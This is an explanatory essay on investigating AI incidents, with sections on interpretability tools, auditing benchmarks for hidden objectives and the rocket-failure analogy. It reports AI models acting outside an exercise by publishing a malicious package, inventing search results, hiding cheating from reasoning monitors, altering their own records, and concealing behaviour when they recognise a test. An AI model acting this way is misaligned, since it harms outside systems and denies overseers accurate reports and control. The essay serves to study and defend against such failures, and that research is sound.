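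In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It had also found a fourth incident, which it had missed earlier because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts left out some that it should have included. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the transcript separately to fresh copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three pieces, about 1 per cent, as real.

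Anthropic then went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, edited the evidence in the transcript and let the model continue many times. When the signs of a real target were stronger, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. The share of runs in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had acted only when it did not suspect a real target, that share should have fallen to about 6 per cent (45 ÷ 89 × 12). So the written belief probably did not drive the action.

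This does not prove that the model was lying. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, so certainty about the target did affect its behaviour. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs what it has read. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and only what it calls weak evidence, from readings of the model's activations, of a mismatch between the model's inner state and its text.

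The reruns also showed how much depended on chance. Another model, an unreleased one, realised that its target was real and stopped at once, which looked like good judgement, but when Anthropic reran it from similar points, it continued the attack in most runs. Rocket investigators almost never learn whether an outcome was typical, because they cannot repeat the flight.

In a third incident, the written reasoning was much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often, as one would expect if its stated reason was the real one.

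The method has weaknesses. In many of the reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside world and AI graders classified the results. The reruns also started partway through, after the model had begun to misbehave. Still, they let Anthropic check the model's written reasoning against its behaviour, and in the worst of the cases the two did not match.

Anthropic also tested whether its new reasoning monitors would have caught the incidents. They caught all but the one involving Mythos 5, which they missed because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI's claim about its monitors concerns agents that openly discussed cheating, which are easier to catch.

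Investigators would still find it hard to do without written reasoning, even if they could check it only occasionally. Claude Opus 4.5 once invented web search results after researchers had planted false and damaging claims about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception, but according to the essay on warning shots, the model's reasoning treated the planted claims as an attack by an outsider, which it had been trained to ignore. Few investigators would have put that cause on a fault tree without reading the reasoning. The essay warns that if future models reason in a form that people cannot read, investigators will need another way to think of possible causes.

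## Interpretability: measuring what happens inside a model

Investigators who doubt a model's written reasoning can examine its activations. If nobody saved them during the run, a developer can recompute them by feeding the transcript through the network again.

The hard part of interpretability is working out what the numbers inside a model mean. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each layer reads the list, adds to its values and passes it on. The model uses the last layer's version to score every possible next token. If a network has 40 layers and lists of 4,000 numbers, a transcript of 1,000 tokens produces 160 million activations.

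### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers train to detect one property:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The h values are the activations at one layer and one token, and the w values and b are the probe's parameters. The second line turns the sum into a probability, p. To build a probe for the agent that deleted the log, researchers would collect transcripts in which a model hides a mistake and others in which it only tidies up. They would then adjust w and b until p was close to 1 for hiding and close to 0 for tidying. Suppose a toy network has only two activations, and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Activations of (2, 1) give a sum of 2 and a probability of 88 per cent. Activations of (0, 1) give a sum of −2 and a probability of 12 per cent.

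Probes take so little compute that a developer can run one on every token a model reads or writes. But researchers need labelled examples to train one, so they can look only for properties that somebody has already thought of.

A probe also picks up anything else that separates the two sets of examples. If the hiding transcripts all involve log files and the tidying ones all involve photographs, the probe may learn to detect log files instead of hiding. It would work perfectly on further transcripts from the same two sets, but it would also flag an agent that deleted a log file just to tidy up. Researchers therefore test a probe on data that differs from its training examples.

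### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find properties they did not choose in advance. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain, the method assumes that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers in its list. The concepts therefore overlap, and each number takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

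f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + d

The encoder, E and c, turns the activations h into feature strengths f, and ReLU sets any negative strength to zero. The decoder, D and d, turns the strengths back into an approximation of the activations, ĥ. Training adjusts all four to reduce the loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. The second term penalises the use of features. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a description with two active features, of strengths 3 and 2, has an error of 0.25. Its loss is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. A description with 40 active features of strength 0.5 might cut the error to 0.05, but its loss would be 0.05 + 2 = 2.05, so training favours the shorter description even though it is less accurate.

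An investigator using the autoencoder cannot see what the active features leave out, which may include the agent's reason for deleting the log.

The loss also has no term that makes features meaningful to people, so a person or another AI model has to read the texts in which a feature is most active and write a label for it. Labellers check the label by using it to predict when the feature will be active in other text. Šekrst and Geld point out that this test cannot distinguish a correct label from one that names something correlated with what the feature responds to. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might really respond to crime fiction, and the label would pass the test until an investigator applied it to office emails.

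### Changing an activation

Probes and autoencoders can show that a pattern is present when a model acts, but not that the pattern affects the action. To test that, researchers change the activations and let the model continue:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction that seems to represent a concept, and α sets how strongly to add it. Researchers call this steering. A negative α weakens the concept, and removing all of h that lies along v is called ablation.

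In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misread the feature, the swap should not have produced that answer.

Šekrst and Geld discuss a weakness in the experiment. The researchers found the Texas feature in a simpler network they had trained to imitate Haiku, so it might not have matched anything in the real model. But they measured the effect on the real model's answer, which makes the check at least partly independent. The work also took a lot of human effort for a single question.

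Researchers can also copy activations from one run into another. A 2024 talk, *Resilience and Interpretability*, describes using this to find where a model stores a fact, such as that Miles Davis played the trumpet. If copying one layer's activations makes the second run give the first run's answer, the information was in that layer. The speaker's laboratory then edited the weights directly to change which instrument the model associated with Davis.

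In late 2024, Transluce, an independent research laboratory, used an intervention to diagnose a common error in language models, the claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had collected the sentences that most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained another AI model to summarise them. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, some of the strongest activations during the wrong answer were linked to the 11 September attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

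In this small but complete failure investigation, the researchers observed a fault, found a suspected cause in the internal record, and confirmed that cause by removing it and seeing the fault disappear.

### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to turn activations into a list of words. It is based on how a slight change to an activation in a middle layer would change the last layer, at the same token and at later ones.

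For a single prompt the answer is a large table of rates of change, called a Jacobian. It mixes the model's general habits with the details of that prompt, so the researchers averaged the tables over 1,000 prompts and many positions within each. The result is one table, J, for each layer. To read an activation list h, they calculate:

scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

J converts the middle layer's list into the form that the last layer uses, and norm rescales the result. U is the model's own table for converting that form into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

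In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model reported rugby. In another test, they asked the model to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers, although neither word appeared in the text the model was writing.

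Investigators most want to know what a model leaves out of its text. The lens has revealed some of this in two models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. One tried to satisfy flawed scoring systems, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". For the deleted log, "hide" near the top of the list would suggest that the model was concealing something, while "clutter" would suggest that it was tidying up.

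However, Gurnee and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept show up more often than not mentioning it. An investigator who finds "secretly" might therefore be seeing the effect of an instruction not to do something secretly. The lens also works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and it gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Its biggest limit is coverage, because the word directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in an activation. That small part still has a large effect on what a model reports. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part the word directions could express and the rest. Swapping the first part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.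 But a cause that never enters the part the word directions can express, such as a habit from training, might not show up in the word list.

### Descriptions in English

Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a method that describes a model's activations in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first copy reads a list of activations and writes a description of it. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations small.

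The researchers report the error as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error of always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation.

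Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt entirely in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cause, but the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had been treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The team therefore searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies still in the original language.

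That discovery comes close to a root cause. The descriptions only suggested it, and the training data confirmed it. Given the symptom, a team without the descriptions might also have thought to check how the data handled languages, so it is hard to tell how much time the descriptions saved.

The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a paper on methods for analysing features, notes that more training does not reduce the rate of such errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and check them by other means.

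Šekrst and Geld think the problem is more fundamental than occasional errors. A successful reconstruction shows that the sentence contained enough information to identify the activation, but the sentence may still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a number plate identifies a car without describing its engine.

Steering does not fully answer them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description that mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit" so that it mentioned "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In a similar test, they changed which answers were described as earning a reward, and the model's choices changed too. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but argue that it could represent an instruction or a leaning towards one answer instead of a belief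 about rewards. An investigator would need to distinguish between these to know whether the agent meant to hide its mistake.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Finding a fault that a model conceals is harder than diagnosing one that researchers can already see. To study the harder task, researchers train models, called model organisms, to have a particular fault. Investigators who have not been told what it is then try to find it. This tests whether access to the model's internals (white-box access) helps them more than access to only its inputs and outputs (black-box access).

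Anthropic ran the best-known contest of this kind in 2025. Its researchers had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit biases in the systems that score answers during training. Anthropic describes this objective as a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams looking for the objective found it.

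A score of three out of four does not show that looking inside the model helped, because auditors who can search the training data may find the objective there without examining any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents and reported that, unlike in earlier work, agents could find the cause without the training data. Agents with the natural language autoencoder also did better than those without it. This is better evidence for white-box tools, but it comes from one model with one fault, and the team that built the tool ran the test.

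### Fifty-six models with secrets

AuditBench tests many more models, 56 in all. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 faults, such as flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They taught the faults through either example conversations or documents describing the fault, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

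| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Black-box, where the investigator writes its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Black-box, where a second AI model writes many prompts: starting the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| The same, but letting the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The same, but letting the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| White-box steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

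The three best tools were all black-box. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their fault from documents and had the simpler training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 points.

Black-box tools helped mostly on the models trained on documents, where raw text continuation probably had an advantage because it resembles that training. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained against confessing, no tool of either type added more than 2.1 points.

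Individual cases show why a tool that finds evidence may not help the investigator. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this in one run of 16 when it could only chat with them. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about governance and regulation, it succeeded in eight runs, and with two of the black-box tools it succeeded in 15. For the models that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the faking. Steering models towards honesty hurt the investigation, because they often admitted to misconduct they had not committed and the investigator pursued these false admissions.

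The investigator in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A stronger model might make better use of ambiguous evidence, so the benchmark results depend on both the tool and the model using it.

### When the model explains itself

White-box tools add little when a model accurately describes its own behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a secret rule. In one scenario, a model sees ten facts, such as whether logging is on and how closely anyone is watching, and decides whether to break a safety policy. The rule depends on one to four of these facts. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

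An AI investigator saw ten of a model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the rest. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Extra information | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
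| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input affects the answer. It was the best white-box tool, and it kept its advantage when the model's explanation was false. Its effect looks small partly because the investigator also had to guess exact thresholds. When the models gave no explanation, it raised the investigator's score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100.

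The sparse autoencoders and the circuit tracer, which maps connections between features, provided no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that most of the weaker tools detected which fact the model was reading, not whether the model used it, much as a thermometer on the wrong tank measures a real temperature but not the relevant one. The models were tiny and their rules artificial, but a tool that fails on a simple planted rule is unlikely to do better on a complicated one that nobody planted.

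### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects unexpected behaviours from models' ordinary replies, rather than faults installed by researchers. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short function that picks a random number. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, which shows that the names had misled the model.

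The researchers then gave another AI model a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held with predictors from three companies and after an overnight search for better settings. Three of the four researchers had helped to build the natural language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

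The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Interventions address this weakness, but Karvonen and colleagues excluded them because a predictor that could alter the model could simply run the experiment. Their result therefore counts against reading activations but does not test steering or ablation.

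Investigators can also edit the prompt and rerun the model, which is cheaper than examining its internals. A full set of edited prompts cost about one or two dollars per behaviour, and changing the input will often reveal the cause faster. Examining the internals makes more sense when reruns are impossible or nobody can think of the right edit.

White-box methods can sometimes suggest that edit. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that changing a concept inside a model often revealed substantial bias in its predictions, even where an ordinary input test had found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias.

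### Test models that mislead

Some of the disagreement between these studies may come from the models they used. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that researchers often damage a model while installing a fault, then draw conclusions about interpretability from the damaged version. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The originals had scored 86 per cent as well as the unmodified model in ordinary conversation, and the retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens, a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens, improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most.

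In a second collection, of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Pando may therefore have put the logit lens at some disadvantage. With only 19 models, the correlation could also reflect some other difference between the training methods.

Deliberately training a fault into a model can also make the tools look better than they are. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on documents about a fault showed traces of it in their activations even when they processed unrelated text. A fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training would probably not leave such an obvious trace. AuditBench's white-box tools did best on models trained on documents, so those results may be a poor guide to how well the tools would detect a naturally occurring fault.

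### How much understanding is enough

The critics' strongest claim is that researchers are nowhere near understanding these systems. In their online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would have to be for the big problems in AI. They contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose engineers could say what every number in it meant. They praise the Transluce diagnosis but point out that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. Though pessimistic about the pace of the work, they consider it valuable and call for far more funding for the field.

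The fractions are guesses about controlling future systems much more capable than today's. An investigator needs to know much less to explain one incident. Transluce did not understand most of Llama, and Anthropic found the mismatched training data without a complete account of Opus 4.6. The failures measured in Pando and in Karvonen and colleagues' tests are a more serious objection to using interpretability to explain incidents, because they concern this narrower task.

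Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its ambitions in 2025. In March it reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Probes restricted to a small number of autoencoder features could fit the training examples, but they did distinctly worse on new kinds of request. The team cut back its work on autoencoders. In December it announced a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods that help with particular safety problems.

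The team kept looking inside models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that DeepMind's December 2025 release was the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. The company calls the tools a microscope and wants to use them to find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

Defenders of the field also argue that black-box methods will soon become less effective. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its models' alignment, wrote that month that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones that use interpretability. One difficulty is that a model that behaves differently whenever it suspects a test could pass every black-box check. The models in AuditBench, by contrast, resist confessing but still show their faults when an investigator finds the right situation.

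Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that white-box tools can help with this. During safety tests, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. When they ablated those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed and that would not have appeared in a transcript of the original test. But people will use the unaltered model, and the ablation might have produced some of the bad behaviour instead of exposing it. To find out, investigators would need to check whether the unaltered model behaves the same way in a test too realistic for it to recognise.

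## How far the comparison between rockets and AI holds

AI developers hope to keep later systems safe by learning from the failures of today's. The experience of rocket engineers suggests when that might work.

1. Engineers learn the cause of a failure only if the record contains something that would have been different had the cause been different.
2. An AI system's behaviour, including its written reasoning, is often the same whichever cause produced it.
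3. Its activations and weights may differ where its behaviour does not.
4. Developers therefore need to see inside their models before they rely on learning from failures.

The opening premise is slightly too strong, because an AI developer could, like Phoenix's engineers, repair every suspected cause at once by changing a model's training data, instructions and monitoring together. This still fails if the real cause is not among those suspected.

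The people who come closest to making this argument use comparisons other than rockets. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a large part of it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that nobody can say precisely why a model chooses one word over another, so people who suspect a model of deceit can't confirm it or rule it out. He thinks testing a model's behaviour for deceit is a bit like looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He compares interpretability to a hospital's MRI scanner, and wants developers to scan a model, treat the problems they find and scan it again.

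In his 2024 talk *Resilience and Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher David Bau described being stranded in Zurich by a worldwide computer failure, in a hotel whose management system had stopped working. The staff still got guests into their rooms with a master key and a paper spreadsheet, because they understood what the system had been doing, could do the job another way and had permission to. They had none of these for the lighting, so they could not stop the lights in his room from coming on every hour. Bau thinks people need the same understanding, control and permission to recover from AI failures. The four-step argument leaves out permission, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in lacked when they wanted to run the main model.

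Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares interpretability to debugging software. The need to understand why a neural network fails is older than today's models. Scientific American describes how a researcher named Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a Humvee, which one day swerved as it approached a bridge. He couldn't tell why from the swerve alone, so he tried to find the cause by looking inside the network.

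Two writers in this debate also use the rocket comparison, but they reach other conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a record is no help if the failure that matters kills everyone, and a writer who goes by plex argues that interpretability may do harm. Before turning to their arguments, this section examines the comparison itself, because AI models differ from rockets in at least four ways that affect what people can prove from a record.

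### Exact numbers without units

An AI developer can have a far more complete record of a model's run than any rocket engineer can have of a flight. A computer calculates the activations, so the developer can save every one exactly, without sensor noise, gaps between readings or a lost radio link.

Unlike rocket telemetry, a neural network's activations have no units. Engineers calibrate a pressure sensor before the flight by applying known pressures and noting the voltages. If 18 millivolts means 3 bar on the test bench, it means 3 bar in flight. Nobody assigns meanings to activations this way. Training sets the weights, and what an activation means depends on how later layers use it.

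Suppose one layer produces the activations (2, 1), and the next multiplies them by the weights (2, −1) and adds the results, which gives 4 − 1 = 3. Rotating both pairs by 90 degrees changes the activations to (−1, 2) and the weights to (1, 2), but the result is still −1 + 4 = 3. A network with all its activations and weights rotated to match would give the same output for every input, even though almost all of those numbers would differ from the originals. An investigator therefore can't interpret a single activation without working out how the network uses it.

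Probes, features and written descriptions are attempts to supply the missing units, and they cover only part of the record. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3 per cent of them. This is like a rocket investigator having 3,000 telemetry channels and labels for about 90.

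Researchers also mostly study activations, not weights. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that this addresses what an AI is thinking but leaves the harder question of why. This is much like the difference between proximate and root cause. A probe might show that the agent deleted the log to hide a mistake, but an investigator would still have to search the training data to learn where the habit came from.

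### Running the failure again

A rocket fails once, but a developer can run a model on the same input as often as it likes. This weakens the last step of the argument, because reruns with an edited prompt, like those of Karvonen and colleagues, can separate causes with little effort and without examining the model's internals.

Seeing inside a model is more valuable when nobody can rerun it under the conditions that mattered. If a model misbehaves only when it classifies an opportunity as real, the misbehaviour may not recur in a rerun that it classifies as a test.

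Reruns also depend on access to the model. Bau estimated that the hardware needed to run Llama 3 405B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, costs about $2 million. His group was starting a shared service that would let scientists read and change a large model's activations without running it themselves. Only the developer can grant that kind of access to a model with secret weights. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers may also hold information that incident reports leave out, and suggest that they keep it for investigators who ask.

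### Training that changes the record

A pressure sensor can break, but measuring the gas in a tank does not change how the gas behaves. An AI model may behave differently if its developer trains it against the measurement. When developers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

The same could happen with activations. The toy probe described earlier multiplied two activations by (2, −1), subtracted 1, and gave an 88 per cent probability of hiding for the activations (2, 1). Suppose the developer penalises the model whenever the probe gives a high reading. The model might learn to stop hiding its mistakes, or training might instead move the activations for hiding to (1, 2). The sum would then be −1 and the probe would give 27 per cent, but later layers could adjust so that the model still hides its mistakes. A developer can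 avoid most of this pressure by keeping the probe out of training and using it only as a check. Some pressure would remain if the developer trained many models and released the one with the best probe score.

An agent can also alter its record directly, as some did in the Hugging Face break-in. If the developer recomputes activations from a transcript that the agent has edited, they will not show what happened in the original run. The developer needs a copy of the transcript that the agent cannot access.

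Rocket investigators have also encountered false records, such as Sapa's forged test certificates, but people falsified those. An AI developer has to allow for the possibility that the model under investigation produced false evidence about itself.

### Laws to check a reading against

Rocket engineers can use physical laws to check one reading against another. In the invented failure, the pressure rose to 1.5 times its normal value and the temperature reading fell from 200 to 183 kelvin. By the gas law, there must have been 1.5 ÷ (183 ÷ 200), or about 1.64, times as much gas as before. If the helium supply is still full, the extra gas did not come from there, so either a reading or the leak theory is wrong.

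Researchers know the exact arithmetic inside a neural network, while engineers never know a rocket tank that precisely. But the arithmetic is the same whether a feature's label is right or wrong, so researchers cannot use it to find a mistake in the label. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gearing that lets its two driven wheels turn at different speeds. The explanation might be correct, but it would not help anyone who wanted to know what the gears do.

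If a tool indicates that a model was planning to conceal something, no law determines what else must be true of the model's activations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that researchers who use some of the newer tools may be "hallucinating the cognition you're trying to monitor". In place of physical laws, researchers can change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, or test the tool on a model with a fault they planted. These checks are useful, but each covers only the cases someone has tried, while the gas law also applies to tanks nobody has tested.

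Rocket builders needed trial and error even though they had physical laws to work from. Early experimenters tried fuels that carried their own oxygen in the same molecule, and largely gave up on the more energetic ones because they tended to explode without warning. People can also improve some crafts without knowing the underlying laws. Yudkowsky likens AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of observations and working recipes but could not predict which new recipe would work. He allows that a politer comparison might be to nineteenth-century metallurgists, who made good alloys without understanding how the crystals in the metal were arranged. But metallurgists who spoiled a batch could melt another, and Yudkowsky's main objection is that the developers of the most powerful AI may not be able to try again after a failure.

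### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time an AI system can cause an irreversible catastrophe. Yudkowsky expects it to come with superintelligence, AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. He argues that if such a system turned against people, it would kill everyone, leaving no one to read the record.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) illustrates this with two NASA spacecraft. Viking 1 had worked on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had let it accept new software by radio in case of trouble. On 11 November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

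The cause of the Viking lander's loss is known, but that knowledge could help only later spacecraft. In Yudkowsky's view, an uncontrolled superintelligence would leave no later attempt that could benefit from the lesson.

His other example is Mars Observer, which was probably lost to a propellant leak. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test hardware in vacuum chambers and knew the physics of every material on board. Even so, no test on Earth had reproduced a slow leak over eleven months without gravity.

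Yudkowsky chose two spacecraft that were lost, but others have succeeded on their first attempt. Viking 1, one of the two, was NASA's first Mars lander, and it touched down safely. He would probably reply that skilled engineers succeed because they take on only projects that ought to work for well-understood reasons. He writes that an aerospace engineer would refuse to use the same methods to build a virus that makes people immortal, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. He thinks researchers understand ageing much better than they understand language models.

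In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, former OpenAI employee Adler contrasts AI with rockets by pointing out that a team that crashes a Mars lander can try again after spending a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars. He adds that nuclear engineers know the exact rate at which a chain reaction runs out of control, while nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes that dangerous.

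### The argument over Starship

Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had tried to make the point using a rocket launch as an example. On 20 April 2023 SpaceX's first complete Starship exploded within minutes of launch. SpaceX called the flight a success, as Whitman Cobb (2023) explained in *Why the explosion of Elon Musk’s SpaceX rocket was a ‘very successful failure’*. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that someone whose most powerful rocket did not fly and land perfectly the first time was not qualified to run a company building human-level AI, and that no other human was qualified either.

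Jeffrey Ladish, who also worries about AI risk, and the investor Paul Graham both objected that the cases differed because a rocket company can recover from losing a rocket. Yudkowsky answered that this difference was what he had meant. He thought a species able to build a safe superintelligence on its first attempt would find a perfect first Starship flight easy, and that humans had just shown they were not such a species. He was not blaming Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, for a failed test, and he conceded he had written the message badly.

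The explosion is weak evidence that succeeding the first time is hard, because SpaceX was not doing everything it could to avoid one. One reply argued that to learn how hard it is, we would need to know how much more SpaceX would have had to spend on other tests to be sure of a good flight. An extra 10 per cent would be manageable, but ten times the cost would make it a hard political problem. The same reply accused Yudkowsky of confusing having no chance to experiment with having no second try at the real thing.

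Musk's remarks support both sides. He called the explosion "roughly what I expected", according to Harrison Dupré. But the engines had damaged the launch pad, and Foust, in *Starship after the dust settles*, quoted Musk as saying, "If we had expected to dig a hole, we would not have flown." SpaceX had expected to fail, but it had not expected that damage to the pad, and it did not yet know why some engines had stopped. Fortune (2023) reported that the next flight, in November, lasted twice as long before it too ended in an explosion. Yudkowsky says nobody can learn by failing with a superintelligence, as SpaceX did with its rockets.

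### Whether smaller failures are enough

Many AI safety researchers reply that smaller failures will come first and that people can study them. Joe Carlsmith accepts the idea of a first critical try but points out that developers still learn from failures that do not end humanity. Paul Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of treating the claim that alignment (making an AI system's goals match its developers' intentions) has to work on the first critical try as if it meant that earlier experiments teach nothing about alignment.

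Yudkowsky denies holding the second view. A commenter who took his side compared the dispute to a painter asking whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question. The question in the dispute is likewise whether the earlier lessons will be enough.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whom Yudkowsky's defenders had accused of misrepresenting him, set out his own position in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He thinks that each new level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce it. If pᵢ is the chance of catastrophe at level i, given that people have survived the earlier levels, then

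chance of surviving all n levels = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If there are five levels and each carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If work on weaker systems halves each risk, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. But if the lessons do not carry over to the last level, and the risk there is 90 per cent, the chance is 0.95⁴ × 0.1, or about 8 per cent. Marks and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about the risk at the last level, and the essay gives no figure for it, as Marks and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research both complained.

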